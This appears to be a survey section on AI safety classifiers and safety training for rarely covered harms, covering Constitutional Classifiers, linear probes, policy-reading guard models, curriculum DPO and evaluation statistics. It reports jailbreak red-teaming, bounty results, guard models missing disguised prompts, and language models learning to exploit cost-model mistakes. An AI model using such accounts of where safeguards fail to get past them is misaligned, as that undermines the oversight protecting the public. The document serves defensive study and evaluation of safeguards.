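The methods described so far try to make the language model safer. An inference-time classifier leaves the model's weights unchanged and blocks harmful exchanges while people are using the system. Developers can retrain or replace the classifier without repeating the language model's safety training. It also classifies each exchange separately, so safe answers in other exchanges don't offset a dangerous one.

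A classifier gives the developers a second chance to stop a harmful answer. If the language model answers 10% of some dangerous requests and the classifier misses 5% of those answers, 0.5% of the requests get a harmful answer. This assumes that the two models fail independently, which may not hold for rare harms. Both are usually pretrained on similar text, so if one fails to recognise a danger, the other may also miss it.

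### Prompts, finished responses and unfinished text

A classifier can check the prompt before the language model answers. Blocking a prompt saves the compute needed to generate a response, but with many prompts it's unclear whether the response will be harmful. The classifier can check the finished response instead, but then the user has to wait for the whole response before any of it appears. The system can also score the text as the language model produces it and stop when the score gets too high. Users can then read along, but they will already have seen any text shown before the system stops.

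The classifier outputs a score $s$, and the system blocks the exchange if $s \ge t$. Lowering the threshold $t$ catches more harm but also blocks more harmless exchanges. Developers can decide how many false alarms they will accept on ordinary traffic and then choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.

If all the classifier's scores are off by the same amount, the error doesn't matter, because the threshold depends on measured error rates. In Han's experiment with two training limits, such an error raised the refusal multiplier and made the language model less safe. A classifier only has to score harmful exchanges higher than harmless ones. If it scores a harmful excuse below an ordinary answer, no threshold can catch the excuse without also blocking the answer.

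### A written list in place of labels

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "constitution", a written list of forbidden and allowed content, defines what the system treats as harmful. The chemical-weapons version, for example, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry and common medicines. Anthropic's short account for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

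Sharma and colleagues then used a "helpful-only" language model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, to turn the list into training examples. The model wrote requests covering the categories on the list, then wrote harmful and harmless responses to each one. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless conversations collected from contractors. Nobody had to label the synthetic examples, because the instructions for writing each one already determined its label.

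When the researchers removed the examples generated from the allowed side of the list but kept the contractors' conversations, the classifiers' detection of attacks fell by more than 40%, probably because the threshold depends on false alarms. A classifier that gives school chemistry a high score needs a high threshold to let it through, and a high threshold also lets through more of the dangerous chemistry.

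The classifiers also worked best when they started from a model that had only been pretrained. Starting from a safety-trained version of the same model made them worse, probably because that version had already learned a broader idea of harm. For instance, it might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution forbids only discussion of explosives connected with chemical weapons. Pandit and colleagues instead started their classifier from a safety-trained chat model. That could still be the better choice when the definition of harm is broad and there are few examples, since the earlier safety training would cover some of the harms the examples miss.

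### Judging a response before it is finished

The system has one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier gives a probability at every token that the *complete* response will turn out to be harmful. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(y,\; p_{T'}\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $y$ is the label for the whole response, and $p_{T'}$ is the classifier's probability after $T'$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the loss from ordinary text prediction, and including it with weight $\lambda$ helps the classifier keep what it learned in pretraining.

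Suppose the classifier's harm probabilities after each of four tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. The system stops the response at the third token, so the later drop to 0.30 has no effect. To match this, training can replace each probability with the highest so far (the running maximum), which gives 0.02, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.70. But then only the highest-scoring token affects the update, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the individual probabilities and shift gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

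Stopping a response partway is useful only if the harmful part hasn't appeared yet. In one test with about 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. The researchers cut off the responses where the response classifier would have stopped them and had a language model judge the text up to that point. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, so the system blocked about 95.5% in time.

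### Measured benefits and costs

The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had ordinary safety training. It blocked 14% of the jailbreak attempts in a test set without classifiers and over 95% with them. The set included kinds of disguise that the training examples had not used. But every attempt was aimed at one of ten questions about chemical weapons, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise a known harm in unfamiliar wording, and much weaker evidence of how many different harms they can recognise.

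On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The classifiers block chemistry conversations much more often than average traffic. Among WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the 26% rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of detection, which supports that explanation.

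The researchers also invited people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets answers to nearly all the questions in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In the paper, the researchers tested the system with an acceptable refusal rate only against automated attacks, so neither experiment shows that a system can refuse few ordinary requests and also withstand thousands of hours of human attacks.

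In a sample of these human attempts, about 14% succeeded against Claude with ordinary safety training. Adding the prompt classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the response classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

Determined attackers have defeated deployed classifiers, including the one in Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in three ways. First, it replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with its prompt. The prompt matters because a sentence like "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless by itself but may be dangerous as the answer to a particular question. The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it.

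This increased compute use by half, so the researchers added a first classifier that uses less compute. It reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the more accurate classifier. If the more accurate classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the first uses a third of a unit, the pair uses $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$ units on average. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. Its threshold has to be low, because a harmful exchange that it misses never gets a second check.

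The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the language model has already computed while writing its response:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of the language model's internal activations at token $t$, and training only has to find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

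A probe must handle responses that begin harmlessly. Suppose two training exchanges have the same opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, which is too high because nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant they set to 1. An opening token with an average score of −4 then gets less than 0.1% of the weight of a token with an average score of 4, so the opening hardly affects training. The averaging also prevents one odd token from stopping a harmless response.

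In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines the probe's and the classifier's scores at nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either part, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The table compares the successive designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

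| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious failures per million attack queries | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. Anthropic estimates that the final design costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker because serious failures were rare. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the first design and one in 198,000 against the final design. If the two were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the final design would appear about one time in seven. The language models being guarded and some details of the attack programme also changed between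 tests.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The table shows a smaller drop of about a third, from 0.073% for the older design. The table gives the better comparison because the 0.38% came from different conversations, a different language model and an earlier classifier with its own threshold. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-classifier design.

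### Most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{1{,}009.5} \approx 0.94\%$$

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the classifier is no less accurate than before. Harmless exchanges are so common that the small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers the harmful exchanges it catches, which are nearly all of them.

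Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless exchanges but misses more harmful ones. In the table, the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a single threshold gives the 95% and 0.1% rates above.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges caught, out of 10 | False alarms per million | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
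| 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 8.5 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 6.8 | 10 | 41% |

Which row is best depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only blocks a response, developers might accept a thousand false alarms to catch nine or ten requests for help with a chemical weapon. If they suspend accounts at the same threshold, they would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one, so they would need a higher threshold or a human review first.

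False alarms also limit how many harms a set of classifiers can cover. Twenty narrow classifiers, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would together block up to 2% of harmless traffic. In the two-stage design, the second classifier can clear most of the first one's false alarms. A single classifier for all twenty harms would avoid adding up the rates, but it would bring back the competition between common and rare harms that weakens a pooled cost model.

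Flags can also make labelling more efficient. In the example, reviewers would find nine or ten harmful exchanges among about 1,010 flagged ones, but would have to read about 950,000 random exchanges to find as many. Labelling flagged exchanges could supply real examples of a rare harm, but only of the forms the classifier already recognises.

### Fixed categories and written policies

A Constitutional Classifier learns one list of forbidden content, and changing that list means generating new examples and retraining the classifier. General-purpose guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard work similarly but cover a broad set of harm categories. Users can change these categories to some extent in the prompt. For example, *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) gives several Llama Guard models a written safety policy in their prompt format.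 But the models learned from examples of the original categories, so they may not recognise a category added to the prompt.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that lets users choose the categories and the threshold for each request. A bank could focus on leaked data and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing site could turn off the filter for political content. This flexibility helps with a rare harm only if the harm already has a category or the guard model can recognize it from a description without having seen examples.

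*SingGuard* (2026) trains a safety classifier to apply policies that users can change at inference time. Its default policy has 27 categories and more than 80 specific risks, but users can narrow the rules, widen them or write new ones. The training data includes different versions of a policy, with labels changed to match, so the same conversation can be harmful under one policy and harmless under another. The model therefore has to use the policy's wording and can't rely on a fixed idea of harm.

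OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models released in October 2025, takes this approach further by reading a developer's policy and reasoning about whether a prompt or response breaks it. A sample policy in *CourtGuard* (2026) forbids declaring a dangerous activity safe without mentioning the risks, but allows general information that advises the reader to consult a professional. The model returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI recommends the models for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for these models, so developers can add those protections by copying text.

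The accuracy figures are disappointing. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* tests models on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels for every policy.

| Model | All policies correct |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
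| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |

This is a demanding measure. If each item had five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. Extra training on applying policies helped, since the larger gpt-oss-safeguard beat the model it started from by 14 percentage points. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the internal version with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding consistent judgements. But an average over policies can't show how well the models apply a policy on a rare harm.

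According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that reasoning can take too much time and computing power for checking everything to be practical. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists it as fitting on a single high-end H100 processor. It also has to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers could reduce the computation by using it only as a second stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already does something similar in its own products, where a light topic filter selects the conversations for a check that takes more computing power.

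### Choosing a response with a learned cost

An inference-time method can also choose among several responses instead of blocking one. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, samples several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ and $c$ come from learned reward and cost models. A small set of prompts is enough to find the $\lambda$ that meets a limit on the average cost, since raising $\lambda$ never increases that average. For Llama-3.2-3B, this gave a $\lambda$ of 0.6. As with C-DPO, LARA can still select a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless, and sampling more responses makes it more likely that the batch contains one. If 5% of responses are harmful in a way the cost model misses, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one. LARA avoids retraining the language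 model, but it still uses a learned cost, trained here on BeaverTails comparisons, and limits its average. In the paper's experiments, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What synthetic examples can and can't supply

With synthetic examples, developers can decide how much data each harm gets. The larger BeaverTails release has only about 550 distinct prompt–response pairs on child abuse, while a language model could write tens of thousands. Sharma and colleagues found that detection improved with more training data and with more kinds of rewriting. But Cunningham and colleagues' probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available data. One generator working from one list tends to produce similar examples, so the ten-thousandth probably improves the classifier much less than the hundredth.

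A classifier also covers only the harms specified in its policy. The chemical-weapons classifiers were trained to let other dangers through. Their constitution lists building a gun, planning a school shooting and hacking into hospitals as allowed, because these are not chemical weapons. This makes sense for a narrow classifier that works alongside other safeguards, but it means that a very high detection rate on one harm is no reason to expect protection against another.

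The policy may need to name specific forms of harm, such as the excuse for a teacher's abuse in the BeaverTails answer. If it forbids only "content that encourages child abuse", a generator will probably write blatant examples, and the classifier may learn nothing about excuses. If the policy also forbids offering innocent explanations for signs of abuse, the generator can write thousands of conversations with different children, adults and situations, each with one answer that excuses the adult and one that helps the child. These conversations could teach the classifier a distinction that a few hundred human labels might not.

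Realistic examples of some harms are also difficult to generate. Most language models refuse to write dangerous instructions, and most developers don't have access to the helpful-only models that Sharma and colleagues used. Generating realistic examples of some material, such as sexual content about children, may itself be illegal. In technical fields, the generator may write instructions that look dangerous but wouldn't work. A classifier trained on these could learn to recognise the topic without learning which details matter, and might block legitimate scientists. The 26% false-alarm rate on graduate-level chemistry questions is consistent with a classifier that relies partly on topic.

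Wrong labels are a further risk. If the generator is asked for a harmless request but writes one that breaks the policy, the example is still labelled "harmless". Sharma and colleagues dropped one source of automatically generated attacks from their improved system because the source's supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. Having people check a sample from each category would catch many of these errors and take far less work than labelling the whole dataset.

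A policy-reading model needs no examples of the particular harm, so it avoids the problems of generating them. It depends instead on what it learned in pretraining and from applying other policies. Like a grader that applies written rules during training, it may lack the expertise to recognise a technical harm.

The language model doesn't train against the scores of either kind of classifier, so training can't push it towards the responses they miss, as it can with a cost model. That protection disappears if developers also use the classifier's output as a training cost, as Pandit and colleagues did. As with written rules in training, a classifier's mistakes are also easier to correct than a cost model's, but somebody has to notice them first. Reviewers who read only flagged exchanges won't find the harm that the classifier lets through.

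## How do these methods perform on harms the training data barely covers?

There is little direct evidence, because most safety evaluations use the same kinds of harm as the training data or report one rate for all harms together. One study of DPO gives results for harms that made up a few percent of its training data, and one study of a small guard model removed whole topics from training. Dai and colleagues' tests of Safe RLHF, Mu and colleagues' tests of rule-based rewards and Han's test of two separate limits include neither measurement. RAD's test on HarmBench used unfamiliar prompts but also gives only one rate for all harms.

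### Thinly covered harms in DPO training

Kumar and colleagues tested whether DPO becomes more reliable on unfamiliar harms when models train on easy pairs before hard ones. They combined pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's public preference data, and had GPT-4o-mini label every response safe or unsafe. Of 92,840 pairs, they kept the 10,931 in which the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. They then trained 8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 that had been "abliterated", meaning their built-in refusals had been removed.

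Their method, Staged-Competence, first measures how hard each pair is. The untrained model answers the prompt, and a sentence encoder turns texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's own answer, $y^+$ the safe response, $y^-$ the unsafe one, and the cosine measures how similar two texts are. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the score is 0.3 and the pair counts as easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.7, the score is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard.

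Training runs in three stages, on the easiest, middle and hardest thirds of the pairs. Within a stage, batches come from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows with the square root of time, so a quarter of the way through, it holds the easiest half. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model. The DPO loss measures progress from the reference model, so this resets every pair's gap to zero and makes the updates strong again. The baseline, standard DPO, uses the same pairs in random order, in a single stage with a fixed reference model, for about the same number of steps.

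The test set had about 1,270 prompts from three public benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into twelve categories. Seven categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts but together made up 39% of the test prompts. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses, with results pooled across all three.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
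| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven rare categories | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
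| The five common categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses most in the rare categories, by 22 percentage points compared with 12 for the common ones. In proportion, though, both rates fell by about three quarters. The common group also includes a catch-all for prompts that aren't clearly harmful, on which both methods often failed. Without the catch-all, the rate for common harms fell from about 13.8% under standard DPO to 2.3% under Staged-Competence. Staged-Competence made the models much safer on rare harms, but these were still more than three times as likely as common harms to get a harmful response, compared with about twice as likely under standard DPO.

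The amount of training data also predicts failure only loosely. Child sexual abuse had the fewest training pairs, about 70, yet neither method produced a harmful response. Professional advice had only slightly more pairs, and standard DPO failed on 42% of those prompts. This is probably because the wording of a request for abuse material makes the harm obvious, while a request for medical or legal advice usually looks ordinary.

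### Familiar tests can miss the difference

Kumar and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately. The next table shows their results, averaged over the three models. The middle column gives the share of held-out pairs from the training data in which the model gave the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one.

| Training | Correct on familiar pairs | Harmful responses on the benchmarks |
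| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard DPO | 86.2% | 23.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 86.2% | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 88.0% | 9.9% |

The growing pool reduced harmful responses by about two fifths, and one of the last two methods gave harmful responses nearly twice as often as the other. Neither difference appears on the familiar pairs, which is good reason to distrust any ranking of safety methods based on test data from the training distribution.

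The choice of starting model mattered more than the order of training. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original models, which still had their built-in safety training, the models gave harmful responses 2.1% of the time after standard DPO and 1.3% after Staged-Competence. Without that earlier training, the better method's rate was 9.9%.

More labels didn't reliably help either. After training on about 45,000 pairs built from BeaverTails, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 72% of the prompts with standard DPO and 66% with Staged-Competence. The rates were 22% and 14% after training on a cleaner dataset a quarter of the size. Kumar and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the worse results, and the larger set also drew its pairs from only 4,617 prompts.

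All these rates depend on the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, which also cleaned the data and sorted the categories. Two of the researchers labeled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 93% of them. But 13 of the 14 disagreements were responses that the researchers judged harmful and GPT-4o-mini had called safe, which is 13% of the 100 it had called safe in the sample. If the same percentage applied to the rare categories, the true rate of harmful responses there would be about 19% for Staged-Competence and 39% for standard DPO. The true rates are probably lower, because the sample included answers from the models before safety training, which may account for a disproportionate share of the misses. Staged-Competence would still be clearly better, but by less than a factor of four.

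### Guard models and missing topics

The seven rare categories still had between about 70 and 250 training pairs each. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests topics with no labelled examples. Islam and Surdeanu trained a guard model on WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, with and without four randomly chosen topics. The model has 86 million parameters, labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and marks the words behind its decision. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

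| Topic | In training | Removed from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud, assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

For three of the four topics, the labels made almost no difference. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the model learned general signs of harm rather than just memorising the words of each topic. They are probably right about violence and fraud, which resemble many other harms. The misinformation result is weaker evidence, because a closely related topic, causing material harm by spreading misinformation, stayed in the training data.

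The guard model performs well on most topics missing from its training data, but copyright is the exception. A request for the text of a novel contains nothing alarming. If the test for each topic used only harmful prompts, an F1 of 62.2 means that the model caught about 45% of them, down from 77%. The two scores would fit a test of 31 prompts, with 24 caught before and 14 after. A harm that looks unlike the others therefore seems to need its own examples or its own rule.

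All the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. A larger version of the guard model scored lower on the WildGuardMix test when it was trained on a different safety dataset, with 79.0 after training on AEGIS2.0 and 87.7 after training on WildGuardMix. The two datasets may also define harm differently, which could explain part of the gap.

*ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from the lists that guard models use, then tested whether the models could identify unsafe content that fell outside the shortened lists. Most did poorly, although ProGuard's own seven-billion-parameter model did better. A guard model can still block content that it puts in the wrong category, so the test doesn't measure how much harmful content the models miss. The results suggest that developers can't rely on a guard model to detect gaps in their list of harms.

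### Newly written prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the published prompts, had an accuracy of 91.0% on those prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

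The comparison exaggerates the drop for some models. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard model that passes nearly everything scores much higher on the published set. The last two columns of the table correct for this by giving the share of harmful prompts caught. These figures are calculated from Young's overall results, with a range because the results on the 10 harmless new prompts aren't known.

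| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three stronger models did perform worse. Llama Guard's score fell by 26 points only because the mix of prompts differed between the two sets. It detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both.

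It is less clear what the drop measures. The guard models may have trained on some of the published prompts, which would inflate their scores on those. Young wrote the new prompts, and some are debatable. One is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many developers would want their system to answer. The new prompts also mostly cover familiar harms in unfamiliar wording, so the results show that a guard model can recognise a harm in one form and miss it in another, but not how it would handle a harm that its training left out.

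### When the judge has the same gaps

If a language model has learned to exploit a cost model's mistakes, evaluating it with the same cost model won't reveal them. Using a different judge trained on the same labels can cause a milder version of this problem.

SafeDPO's main safety scores appear to come from the Safe RLHF group's "unified" cost model, which was fitted to all three rounds of data. SafeDPO was itself trained on safety labels that the same group collected. Kim and colleagues call the cost model independent, but if the group's crowdworkers consistently labelled some kind of harm as safe, both SafeDPO and the cost model could have learned the same mistake.

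In Kim and colleagues' results, the choice of judge changed whether Safe RLHF or SafeDPO scored better on helpfulness and average cost. They first scored responses with reward and cost models nearly identical to those that Safe RLHF trains against. Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3, and Safe RLHF also had the lower average cost, −11.8 compared with −7.7. With the unified models as judges, SafeDPO was slightly more helpful and had the lower average cost, −6.0 compared with −3.6. SafeDPO had the higher share of harmless responses under both sets of judges.

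As a partial check, GPT-4 rated all 798 of SafeDPO's test responses safe, compared with 96.6% of Safe RLHF's. Since GPT-4 isn't a product of the group's labels, SafeDPO's lead is probably not just an artefact of the cost model. But GPT-4's instructions listed the same 14 categories of harm that Safe RLHF's crowdworkers used, which may have made it less likely to flag other harms. It also seems to have been lenient. Human annotators rated 5.7% of SafeDPO's responses to 100 of the test questions unsafe, while GPT-4 rated none of the 798 unsafe, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

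The judges also disagree about particular prompts. The cost model scored 25 of SafeDPO's responses as harmful, and Safe RLHF failed on 16 of the same prompts by the same measure. Safe RLHF failed on 11% of prompts overall, so if the two methods failed independently, they would share about three failures. Perhaps both methods are weak on those prompts, or perhaps the cost model overestimates the harm of almost any answer to them. GPT-4 rated all 25 of SafeDPO's responses safe, which favours the second explanation, but this is weak evidence because GPT-4 is a lenient judge. Human labels for the 25 responses could show which explanation is right.

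The human ratings best address the problem of shared judges, since the annotators worked for a different research group. But they provide little evidence about rare harms, because the 100 questions came from the same dataset as the training data, and a harm that makes up 1% of that dataset would account for about one question.

### How many tests are enough?

A perfect score on a few prompts is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

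$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In Kumar and colleagues' test set, about 23 prompts concerned child sexual abuse. If each prompt is counted once, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. Testing three models on the same 23 prompts adds less information than using new prompts would, because a prompt that one model handles well is probably easy for the others. Hundreds of prompts that a language model has written from one template have the same problem.

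Mistakes by the judge further raise the upper limit on the true failure rate. If the judge misses a third of harmful responses, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% even when 300 tests report no failures.

Comparing two methods usually takes more prompts than testing one. If one method fails on 8% of prompts about a rare harm and another fails on 4%, researchers would need about 550 prompts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would need somewhat fewer if they tested both methods on the same prompts.

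### A comparison that would settle the matter

Researchers could compare the methods directly by using each one to train the same base model, with the same harms held out of the training data and the same number of hours of human work. Those hours should include writing rules and checking graders as well as labeling, because a method that needs few labels may need a lot of expert writing.

The held-out harms should include some that sound dangerous and some that don't, since the copyright result suggests the second kind is harder. Researchers would have to remove every example of each harm from the training data, including those filed under another category. Otherwise the test would have the same flaw as the misinformation result, where a near-duplicate topic stayed in.

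Methods that use written rules or synthetic examples can cover a harm that has no labels, so removing labelled examples isn't enough to test them. Each method therefore needs at least two tests. The first measures how well it generalises to a harm the developers don't know about, which appears in no label, rule or category. The second measures how easily developers can fix a gap once they find it, using a small amount of data or work, perhaps 30 labelled examples or 30 hours writing and checking a rule.

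After training, people who haven't seen the training data would write at least 300 prompts for each harm, along with harmless prompts on the same subjects to measure over-refusal. Other people, with relevant expertise where the harm is technical, would judge the responses without knowing which method produced them. No cost model, grader or classifier used in training should be used for judging. Testing five methods on six harms, with 300 prompts per harm, would produce 9,000 responses to harmful prompts, or 27,000 with three training runs per method. Safe RLHF's crowdworkers labelled slightly more pairs than that in each round.

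The comparison would also have to control for the size of the helper models, since a large grader may recognize a held-out harm from its own pretraining. If only the rule-based method used such a model, any advantage might come from the larger model and not from the rules. Researchers could test this by having the same large model label preference pairs for SafeDPO and training examples for the cost model.
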